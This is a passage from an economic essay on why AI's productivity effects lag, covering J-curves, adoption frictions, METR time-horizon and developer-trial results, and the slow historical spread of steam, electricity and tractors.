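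Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year and together produce $10 million of output, or $50 an hour. For two years they spend a tenth of their time reorganizing the firm's work around AI. From the third year on, they produce 15% more than they did at the start. The table values the reorganization at the output the firm gives up to do it.

| Year | Measured output | Measured output per hour | Unmeasured investment | True output per hour |
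| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10 million | $50 | none | $50 |
| 1 | $9 million | $45 | $1 million | $50 |
| 2 | $9 million | $45 | $1 million | $50 |
| 3 | $11.5 million | $57.50 | none | $57.50 |

Measured productivity would fall by 10%, stay there for a year and then jump by 28%. True productivity would not change for two years and would then rise by 15%. The firm gives up $2 million in total and then gains $1.5 million a year, so it has made back the $2 million by early in year 4. Someone who judged the technology in year 2 would think it was harmful.

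The dip would be harder to see in a whole economy. If firms that produce a tenth of national output all began such a project in the same year, national productivity growth would be about one percentage point lower that year. If they began in different years, the effect would be smaller and more spread out.

American productivity shows no obvious dip. It grew by about 2.4% a year over the three years to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). The rise began before most companies had adopted AI, so AI probably didn't cause it. Carollo and colleagues agree that it mostly reflects earlier factors. Faster growth from other causes could be hiding a dip.

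The early dip may also be small. Yotzov and colleagues found only light use among executives, which doesn't suggest that their firms are spending a tenth of all working time on rebuilding. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that most adopters rent their intangible capital from the companies that supply the AI. Renting a finished tool takes a firm less effort than building one, so the dip should be shallower, although renting doesn't remove the six days of approvals.

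This weakens the J-curve as a defence of the lag view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the lack of an economy-wide effect fits either slow integration or the early part of a J-curve. It would also fit a technology that never pays off. The theory predicts a later rise only for firms that are making the investment now, so it doesn't yet predict one for a firm that has bought licences and changed nothing else.

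### What the Federal Reserve heard in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs held a conference in San Francisco, which included a panel on how AI will reshape the economy (San Francisco Fed, *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference*, 2026). Economists told the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that firms, not the technology, set the pace of adoption, and that use of AI is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They still warned that white-collar workers may go through something like the "China shock", when competition from Chinese imports cost many American factory workers their jobs.

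Good data support the description of AI adoption as "wide but shallow". *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey of US workers to measure adoption by occupation and by task. According to Equitable Growth's summary of the same title, at least one in five workers uses AI on the job in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations. Adoption is far lower for single tasks, exceeding 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks and 70% in none. Even in the occupations that use AI most, different people use it for different parts of the job.

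These data are some evidence that firms set the pace, since people who do very similar work differ a lot in whether they use AI, as Bick and colleagues point out. Two accountants with the same tasks can get the same models, so a difference in model ability can't explain why only one of them uses AI, but their employers, habits or training might. If AI saved each of them five hours a week, though, the one who didn't use it would probably hear about it fairly soon. Such large differences between similar workers are easier to explain if the benefit is still modest for many tasks, and the size of the benefit depends on the technology.

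The company bosses at the conference described much larger benefits. Max Levchin, who heads the lender Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. Those two figures describe the same gain, since an engineer who does five times as much work does each piece for a fifth of the cost. Levchin was also talking about software, where models are strongest. Executives at US firms more generally report productivity gains, but Baslandze and colleagues find that the measured gains are smaller than the perceived ones.

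The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the task force, blamed the law. He divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow-changing ones, such as health care, education and housing, which he said "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". Because Americans spend so much on the slow group, he thinks overall growth may hardly rise. He has a point about licensing, but the doctors at Providence are saving hours of paperwork even though health care is in his slow group.

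### Ways around the frictions

People who expect faster change can reasonably reply to most of this that old firms don't have to reform if new ones can replace them. A start-up has no old procedures to redesign and can hire people who already like working with AI. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, told the Fed conference that twice as many new businesses were launching on Stripe each week as a year earlier. Brown reports that start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own.

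But replacement takes time too. Suppose firms built around AI have 1% of a market, and their sales double every year relative to everyone else's. They would have half the market in just under seven years. If each doubling took three years, they would need about twenty. Stripe's figure covers launches, not sales, so we can't tell from it which growth rate is closer to reality, and many of the new businesses may stay tiny.

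Competition could also force established firms to adopt AI faster. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws could beat more careful rivals. Such pressure should work well in software or advertising, where customers can leave within a month, but it works badly on a city's only large hospital and not at all on air traffic control.

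The most ambitious reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would do its own integration, including connecting the old databases and writing the training material. This fits Byrnes's comparison to skilled immigrants. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They are right about some limits, but not about connecting databases.

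Some of the friction that slows adoption today probably exists because models aren't yet good enough to remove it, and that part should shrink as they improve. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere put its models to use, and some of those engineers worked directly with farmers. OpenAI presumably wouldn't have sent people if its models could have done this work alone.

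| Friction | Can a new firm avoid it? | Could a very capable AI shorten it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement and security review | Yes, for its own tools, but its large customers still have to review what it sells | The paperwork, but not the budget cycle |
| Regulation and liability | No | The application, but not the trial or the law |
| Redesign of work | Mostly | The planning, but not the internal politics |
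| Retraining | Mostly | Yes, in most cases |
| Missing or scattered data | No, and it usually starts with less data | Yes if scattered, more slowly if unwritten |
| Resistance by staff | Mostly, while it is small | No, and it may cause more |

Even if all three replies are right, regulation and liability would still slow adoption. So would the need to redesign institutions that have no competitors, such as courts, which no rival can replace. Organised opposition from workers may also slow it, especially where they can get politicians to protect their jobs. The other frictions seem likely to last only months or years, and better AI should shorten most of them.

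A delay of decades is therefore plausible for hospitals, schools and public agencies, but much less so for software, marketing or design. Even in hospitals and schools, the length of the delay depends on what legislators and voters decide. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns will, and should, slow adoption in dangerous settings, so their forecast is partly a recommendation that governments could choose not to follow.

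## Shortfalls that benchmarks miss and workplaces reveal

Language models can do well in tests and badly at work, as Epic's sepsis tool did in hospitals. A model with excellent scores may still be of little use because it makes too many small mistakes on long jobs, lacks information about the particular workplace, produces work that takes too long to check, or has poor judgment about things that nobody can score quickly. All four problems would support the shortfall view, but some could disappear within months and others might last much longer.

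### Small error rates on long tasks

If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing it correctly. To finish 99% of such jobs correctly, they would have to get 99.99% of the steps right. This compounding of errors is one way Narayanan and Kapoor's capability-reliability gap can arise. The calculation underestimates the success rate of a coding agent that sees its program crash and goes back to fix it. It is more realistic for mistakes that go unnoticed, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

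METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long skilled people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which is to time skilled professionals on most of the tasks, run the model six times on each, and fit a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% horizon of any public model at about 27 hours.

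Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. We can get a rough idea by assuming that a model fails at a constant rate per hour of human work. The length of task it completes with probability *p* is then

*t = 27 hours × ln p / ln 0.5*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table assumes that horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months, which is the pace that Kinniment and colleagues estimate for the 50% horizon. It gives the time until the horizon in that row would reach 27 hours.

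| Success rate | Time horizon | Months until it reaches 27 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 |

METR does expect horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

However, the assumption of a constant failure rate seems to be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So the outcome depended more on the task than on bad luck at some step. Users who know which tasks the model can do can rely on it for those. Retrying the tasks it always fails is pointless, but users may not find out which these are until they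 have lost time on them.

Data from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the failure rate per hour of task length were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

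### What a newcomer doesn't know

METR designs its tasks so that the instructions include everything a person or a model needs. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project would be faster. If they were four times faster, a horizon of 27 hours would correspond to less than seven hours of their work. At the rate METR measures, a fourfold difference amounts to about seven months of progress.

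Meeting a project's standards can also be harder than solving the problem. SWE-bench measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, using automated tests to check each fix. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject many human contributions, so this doesn't mean that the benchmark overstates ability by a factor of two. But METR also found that scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automated tests do the scoring.

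Some of this local knowledge is easy to supply. If a model writes acceptable code once somebody gives it a page of conventions, it already had the ability, and the lack of that page was adoption friction. Other knowledge comes only from doing the job and being corrected. A model needs continual learning to acquire it, which Dwarkesh finds missing.

If a new employee gets 10% of her decisions wrong at first and halves that rate every six months, a model that gets 5% wrong and never learns will do better than her for six months. After 18 months, she will make a quarter as many mistakes as the model. Switching to a better model in the meantime would reduce general mistakes, but not those that come from missing local details, such as which customer hates phone calls. The firm could also keep notes of every correction for the model to read before each task, but that works only if someone can put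 the lesson into words and the model picks out the right note from thousands. Amodei's hope that longer inputs will be enough more or less assumes that this will work for most jobs, which Dwarkesh doubts.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a person needs *H* hours to do a task herself. An AI gets it right with probability *p*, and she needs *C* hours to brief the AI and check its work. If it fails, she does the whole task from scratch. Delegating then takes her *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H* hours on average, which is less than *H* only if

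*C < p × H*

Checking has to take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time she would have needed to do the task herself. For a three-hour task at OpenAI, briefing and checking had to take less than 41 minutes in March, when the success rate was 23%, and less than 83 minutes in October, when it was 46%. For inference code, checking had to take less than a quarter of the time needed to write the code.

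The formula slightly underrates the agents. A failed attempt often contains something useful, and OpenAI's figures count only tasks that agents completed without help, so a task on which the researcher answered one question doesn't count as a success. OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents worth using. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of them run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, although they presumably don't pay these bills themselves. Even an agent that fails three times out of four can be worth having if its failures are quick to spot.

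Reviewers also miss things. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on a task that takes a person four hours, and checking its work takes one hour. If the reviewer catches every failure and redoes the task herself, delegating takes 1.4 hours on average. If she misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 100 hours to put right, the average rises to about 2.4 hours, which is still faster than doing the task herself. If a missed failure takes 400 hours to put right, the average is about 5.4 hours and she should do the task herself, assuming she wouldn't make the same mistakes. A marketing agency and a law firm could therefore agree about how good a model is and sensibly make opposite decisions about using it.

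Better models raise *p*, but they don't necessarily lower *C*. They produce longer work, and a reviewer who hasn't found a mistake in weeks may stop checking carefully. Checking takes little effort where a computer can do it, as Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis proof. Most of the European workers who said that review was using up their gains have nothing like Lean.

### METR's trials with software developers

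The best-known measurement of AI's effect on real work is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026). This fits the two previous explanations rather well, because the developers had much more context on their projects than any model had and needed to check AI output against high standards.

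The models in that trial are now very old, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. But the trial still gives a reason to be cautious about revealed preference. The developers could choose not to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it, yet they used it enough to slow themselves down. If even experts can misjudge whether a tool saves them time, how much they use it can overstate its value as well as understate it.

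METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

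Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. METR also calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

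A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if it leaves out even one task that AI greatly speeds up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks. Eight take five hours each without AI, which cuts that time by 5%. The ninth takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 40, a saving of a third. If she submits only the eight smaller tasks, the trial shows a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks where METR had prohibited AI use.

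METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the average at 6% for the whole sample, with effects of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Selection was already a problem in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown it found may therefore overstate the harm.

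The refusals are some evidence that AI had become very useful, since people were turning down $50 an hour to do tasks they chose themselves. But they are not proof. One of the original developers hesitated to come back because "I really like using AI!", and people can like a tool that doesn't save them much time. METR found in the first trial that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable. It is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. The last design would stop people from holding back tasks but make it even harder to recruit for the group without AI.

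### Judgment without quick feedback

Models have improved at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever scored well. A computer that can test an attempt in one minute can score 1,440 attempts in a day. Learning whether a research direction was a good choice may take six months, and even then people may disagree.

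We should therefore expect models to improve faster at work that is easy to check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 was partly an attempt to find out. METR had been running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November version added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that a computer can't score.

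Progress was very fast on tasks with checkable answers. Besides the doubling time of 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks she decided this was much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original prediction, but the new tasks are harder, so the two numbers aren't really comparable.

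Models did worse on the judgment tasks. They designed no evaluations that METR's staff rated useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as placing newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings seem to conflict, though perhaps the best designs were acceptable but nobody would have bothered to run them. Either way, models improved a lot in a year but still didn't do the job well enough for METR to hand it over to them.

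Designing evaluations is METR's work, so its staff are good judges of it, but they are a small group with particular tastes. METR's tests of individual models showed similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks, although it solved some software problems that no public model METR had tested had solved before. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR made that judgment in September, before it finished its much better informed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*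 (2026).

Human experts can grade work that a computer can't. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, launched in September 2025, covers 44 occupations and uses tasks written by people who work in them, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are probably out of date.

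GDPval is better evidence about office work than a bar exam, because its tasks require the work a client would receive. But each task comes with the files the model needs, and the model submits one piece of work without talking to anyone or revising it after feedback. This leaves out most of the local knowledge and all of the learning on the job. The win rate also doesn't include the time someone would spend checking the work, or show how bad the losing work was. A 71% win rate is much more worrying if a few of the losses contain a dangerous drug dose than if they are all slightly duller presentations. The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on whole freelance projects, comes closer to paid work.

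### Whether the gaps close as scores rise

People who expect rapid change can reply that AI is improving as quickly at real work as it is on benchmarks. If so, even a large gap means only a short delay. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based horizons and OpenAI's in-house figure. That is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rate, performance on real work would be only 18 months behind.

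OpenAI's own numbers offer some support for this. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October they succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

Naam argues that the gap is widening. He writes that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than expected from benchmark trends. By his comparison with the best models of early September, the in-house length was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

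Both sides may be right, because they are looking at different success rates. We can fit a METR-style curve to OpenAI's four percentages, treating the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long.

| Success rate | Length of task in March | Length of task in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 1.7 hours | 6 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% row extrapolates far beyond the data, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's comparison implies. If the table is roughly right, the length of task that agents complete about a third of the time was doubling every four months, nearly as fast as METR's horizons, while the length they complete reliably was doubling only about every year and a half. At the slower pace, five doublings would take almost eight years instead of 18 months.

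That doesn't necessarily mean the models lack ability. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks people give agents may be impossible. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, or so vague that nobody could carry them out without asking a question. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest. With a constant failure rate, that would make its 80% horizon nearly four times shorter. This alone wouldn't slow the horizon's growth, but people probably also hand over harder and vaguer tasks as agents get better, which would slow it.

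A good way to settle this would be to give the same requests to a human colleague and count how often she finished without coming back with questions. If she did so for only 85% of them, much of the apparent shortfall would come from poor instructions, and Chatterji would be right to blame the users. If she did so for 99%, the agents would be missing something important.

Small errors and the need for checking seem likely to delay AI's impact, probably by months for software and perhaps by a few years for work where mistakes are expensive. These problems shrink as success rates rise, and firms can use testing and review to work around some of what remains. The lack of local knowledge could also prove to be only a delay if written notes substitute well enough for learning on the job.

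Progress in judgment is harder to predict. The jump from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is some evidence that the gap will close, but it is one change on one kind of task, rated by one organisation's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models could therefore be closing this gap quickly or hardly at all, and it might be some time before anyone could tell.

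## Whether past general-purpose technologies spread slowly because they were still improving

Steam engines, electric motors, tractors and hybrid corn all eventually came into very wide use, so we can ask what delayed them. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Slow users may not be the only reason, because the technologies were also improving, and a steam engine built in 1870 was much better than one built in 1770.

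One explanation of slow spread is that the technology was worth buying from early on, but people took a long time to hear about it, trust it and rearrange their work around it. The economist Edwin Mansfield modeled this idea mathematically in the 1960s. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) describes his model as one in which firms learn about an innovation through chance contact with firms that already use it, much as people catch a cold. This produces an S-curve of adoption.

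The other explanation is that the early technology wasn't worth buying for most uses. At any moment, most of the people who would profit from it had bought it, and the rest were right not to. More people bought it as it improved or got cheaper, or as the alternative got more expensive. The economic historian Paul David calls this a "moving equilibrium", an idea he developed while studying mechanical reapers in the American Midwest before the Civil War. Farmers with a lot of grain bought reapers first. For others to follow, the price of labour relative to machines had to rise, and McCormick's 1834 design needed the improvements he patented in 1845.

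If a reaper costs $40 a year to own and saves $1 per acre of wheat, it pays only on farms with more than 40 acres of wheat. A better design that saves $2 per acre pays on any farm with more than 20. When most farms are medium-sized, a steadily falling threshold makes adoption follow an S-curve too, even if every farmer knows all about reapers from the first day.

So we can't tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right. David makes this point about several models of diffusion that fit the same data equally well. To choose between them, we need to know what the technology cost and could do at each date, and what people would have used instead.

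Slow users lengthen the adoption delay in the sum from the start of the report. If the technology is still improving, the date of sufficient ability is later instead, and it differs from one use to another.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) collects figures on steam power in Britain after that. The annual costs are for a textile mill near Manchester, except the first, which is for an older type of engine that pumped water out of mines. They are in the prices of the time, and the last is for 1910.

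| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam's share of all power | Annual cost per steam horsepower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 47% | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.00 |

Steam took 60 years to catch up with the water wheel, mainly because it burned so much coal. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's needed 12.5. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds in the middle of the 19th century, and very high-pressure engines reduced it to 2 pounds in the early 20th. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water power for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s.

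Crafts uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He adds the extra steam equipment per worker, weighted by the share of national income that the equipment earned, to the saving from getting the same power more cheaply. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 in constant prices. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, this saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8% of GDP, which is equivalent to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the 40 years.

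When he does this for factory engines, railways and steamships together, steam adds 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, and 0.20 between 1830 and 1850. Its contribution peaks at 0.41 between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent. The estimates leave out wider benefits, such as cities growing up around steam-powered factories, but Crafts thinks these also came mostly after 1850.

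Users of steam don't seem to have been especially slow to adopt better engines. Engineers in Cornwall were using high-pressure engines early in the 19th century because coal was expensive for the tin mines there. The Lancashire cotton mills didn't follow, because they had cheap coal and needed a reliable source of power. High-pressure engines made economic sense for them only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

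Ships are an even clearer example. A steamship has to carry its own fuel, so an inefficient engine leaves little room for cargo. The first continuous steam crossing of the Atlantic took place in 1838, when marine engines burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. In 1870 steamships still couldn't make money on voyages longer than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could reach the Far East and California. Shipowners on the longer routes had known about steam for fifty years but kept using sail because it was better for them.

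Better engines explain only part of steam's spread, however. Between 1800 and 1830 the cost of steam power in Manchester didn't fall, yet Britain's steam horsepower rose almost fivefold and steam's share of all power more than doubled. Mill owners may have been slowly learning about a machine that was already profitable, or the cotton industry may have been growing and running out of good sites for water power. We can't tell which from the national figures.

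Railways also show that steam could spread fast once somebody had built the right product. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of Britain's GDP. Steam is good evidence for the shortfall view because, for most of the first 80 years, low use was a fairly accurate sign that the engines weren't good enough for most jobs.

### Factory electrification

Electricity is the standard example for people who blame slow reorganisation. In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers were everywhere but productivity was growing slowly. David's short paper that year, "The Dynamo and the Computer", argued that the same thing had happened with electricity (a dynamo is an electric generator). History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* gives his dates. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New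 York had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 an observer would still have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories drove their machines. One big engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and if the engine broke down the whole factory could stop.

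The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn their existing shafts. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This saved little unless electricity was cheaper than steam. Engineers later divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and switch off the ones they weren't using. The engineers Devine quotes agreed that electric drive saved energy, but thought the better organisation that came with it mattered more.

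The dates fit this account well. Steam still provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900. Electric motors overtook it by 1920 and reached 78% in 1929. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by only 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for four decades, rose by half in the 1920s. Much else changed in American industry after the First World War, so electricity can't account for all of these gains.

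But early motors were also poor. Before 1885 they usually had less than one horsepower, which limited them to very small jobs. In 1889 all the electric motors in American manufacturing came to a little over 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of one percent of the sector's total. A lecturer who compared costs in 1891 reported that electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power and steam for large amounts. Young power companies charged a lot for large supplies or couldn't provide them. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, similarly writes that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, so it had to offer something steam couldn't easily provide.

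Old equipment caused a further delay because it didn't pay to scrap steam plants that still worked, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online retelling of David's paper. Suppose a factory costs $60,000 a year to run on steam or $45,000 on electricity, plus $30,000 a year for the building and equipment in either case. Anyone building a new factory will choose electricity, at $75,000 instead of $90,000. But an owner who has already paid for a steam factory will keep it, because running it costs $60,000 a year and replacing it with an electric one would cost $75,000 a year. If factories last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them will still use steam after 15 years, even though every owner knows the costs and chooses the cheaper option.

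Improvement can shorten this delay. If a better layout lowers the running cost of the electric factory to $25,000, its total cost is $55,000, and it pays to scrap the steam factory immediately.

Both causes slowed the spread of electricity, and they overlapped. Weak motors and expensive power seem to be the main reasons for the first fifteen years or so of delay, which fits the shortfall view. Firms spent much of the next thirty years replacing old plants and learning to lay out new ones, which fits the lag view, although electricity was presumably still getting better and cheaper too. Some older plants kept using electric motors to turn their shafts until the 1960s.

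### Tractors in a model without frictions

American farmers had a reputation for adopting the tractor too slowly. The price of a mid-sized tractor fell sharply between 1910 and 1920. It was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but far more farmers bought tractors in the later period. One study of the Corn Belt, the Midwest's main corn-growing region, found that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

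Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers weren't slow to adopt tractors. The alternative was a team of horses, which needed more labour, so the advantage of a tractor depended on wages. Farm wages barely changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors also improved. Manuelli and Seshadri's index of tractor quality, which they estimated from the prices and features of almost every model sold, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price rose only modestly.

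To see how both changes work, suppose ploughing a field takes either $2 worth of horses and ten hours of labour, or $5 worth of tractor and three hours of labour.

| | Cost with horses | Cost with a tractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage of 20 cents an hour | $4.00 | $5.60 |
| Wage of 60 cents an hour | $8.00 | $6.80 |
| Wage of 20 cents, and a better tractor that costs $3 per field | $4.00 | $3.60 |

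The farmer should switch if wages rise or the tractor improves, even if only one of these happens.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model is a much more careful version of this. Each year, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land at that year's prices. They know everything they need to know, and changing the mix costs them nothing. They can also rent any input, so a farmer with a small field can hire a tractor for an afternoon instead of buying one. The number of tractors bought in a year is

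*tractors bought = (tractor services wanted − services from surviving tractors) / quality of a new tractor*

"Services" here means the amount of work the tractors do. If farmers want 1,000 units of work and their old tractors still supply 900, they need another 100. If each new tractor supplies 2 units, they buy 50.

The two economists then fed in the actual wages, prices, interest rates and quality for 1910 to 1960. The model produced an S-curve very close to the real one without assuming any slow learners. It also predicted farm employment and land prices fairly well, though it wasn't designed to explain them. When they held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Holding quality at its 1910 level made the model predict far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. The price of horses hardly mattered, because it was a small part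 of the cost of farming with them.

This result is impressive but calls for some caution. Manuelli and Seshadri set some of the model's parameters to match the actual ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from the same history of tractors and horses that they wanted to explain. The real test is therefore how well the model fits the years in between. They also smoothed prices and wages over five years, which they acknowledge partly stands in for the cost of adjusting. With that smoothing, a model in which farmers are well informed and react quickly may be hard to distinguish from one in which they take a couple of years to react.

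The result also depends on how easily tractors can replace horses. They estimate that a 1% fall in the cost of tractor work relative to horse work raises the ratio of tractor work to horse work by about 5.5%. When they assumed that the ratio would rise by only 1%, with similar assumptions about labour, the model predicted far too few tractors.

They have therefore shown that tractors could have spread slowly without frictions, but not that there were none. They say it is an open question how far their result applies to other technologies. Still, it seriously weakens the case for treating a slow S-curve as proof that users are slow.

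Tractors also improved by becoming useful for more kinds of work. Gross finds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors were useful for only a few kinds of farm work. They spread rapidly for those uses, and reached other crops and tasks only when the technology became more general. National adoption figures therefore include many farms where the tractor was not yet useful.

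The tractor only partly supports the shortfall view. Farmers also bought more tractors because wages rose, which did not make the tractor itself any better. In the early 1930s, farm labour became so cheap that tractors were a worse deal, and anyone judging them by their sales would have wrongly blamed the machines.

### Hybrid corn
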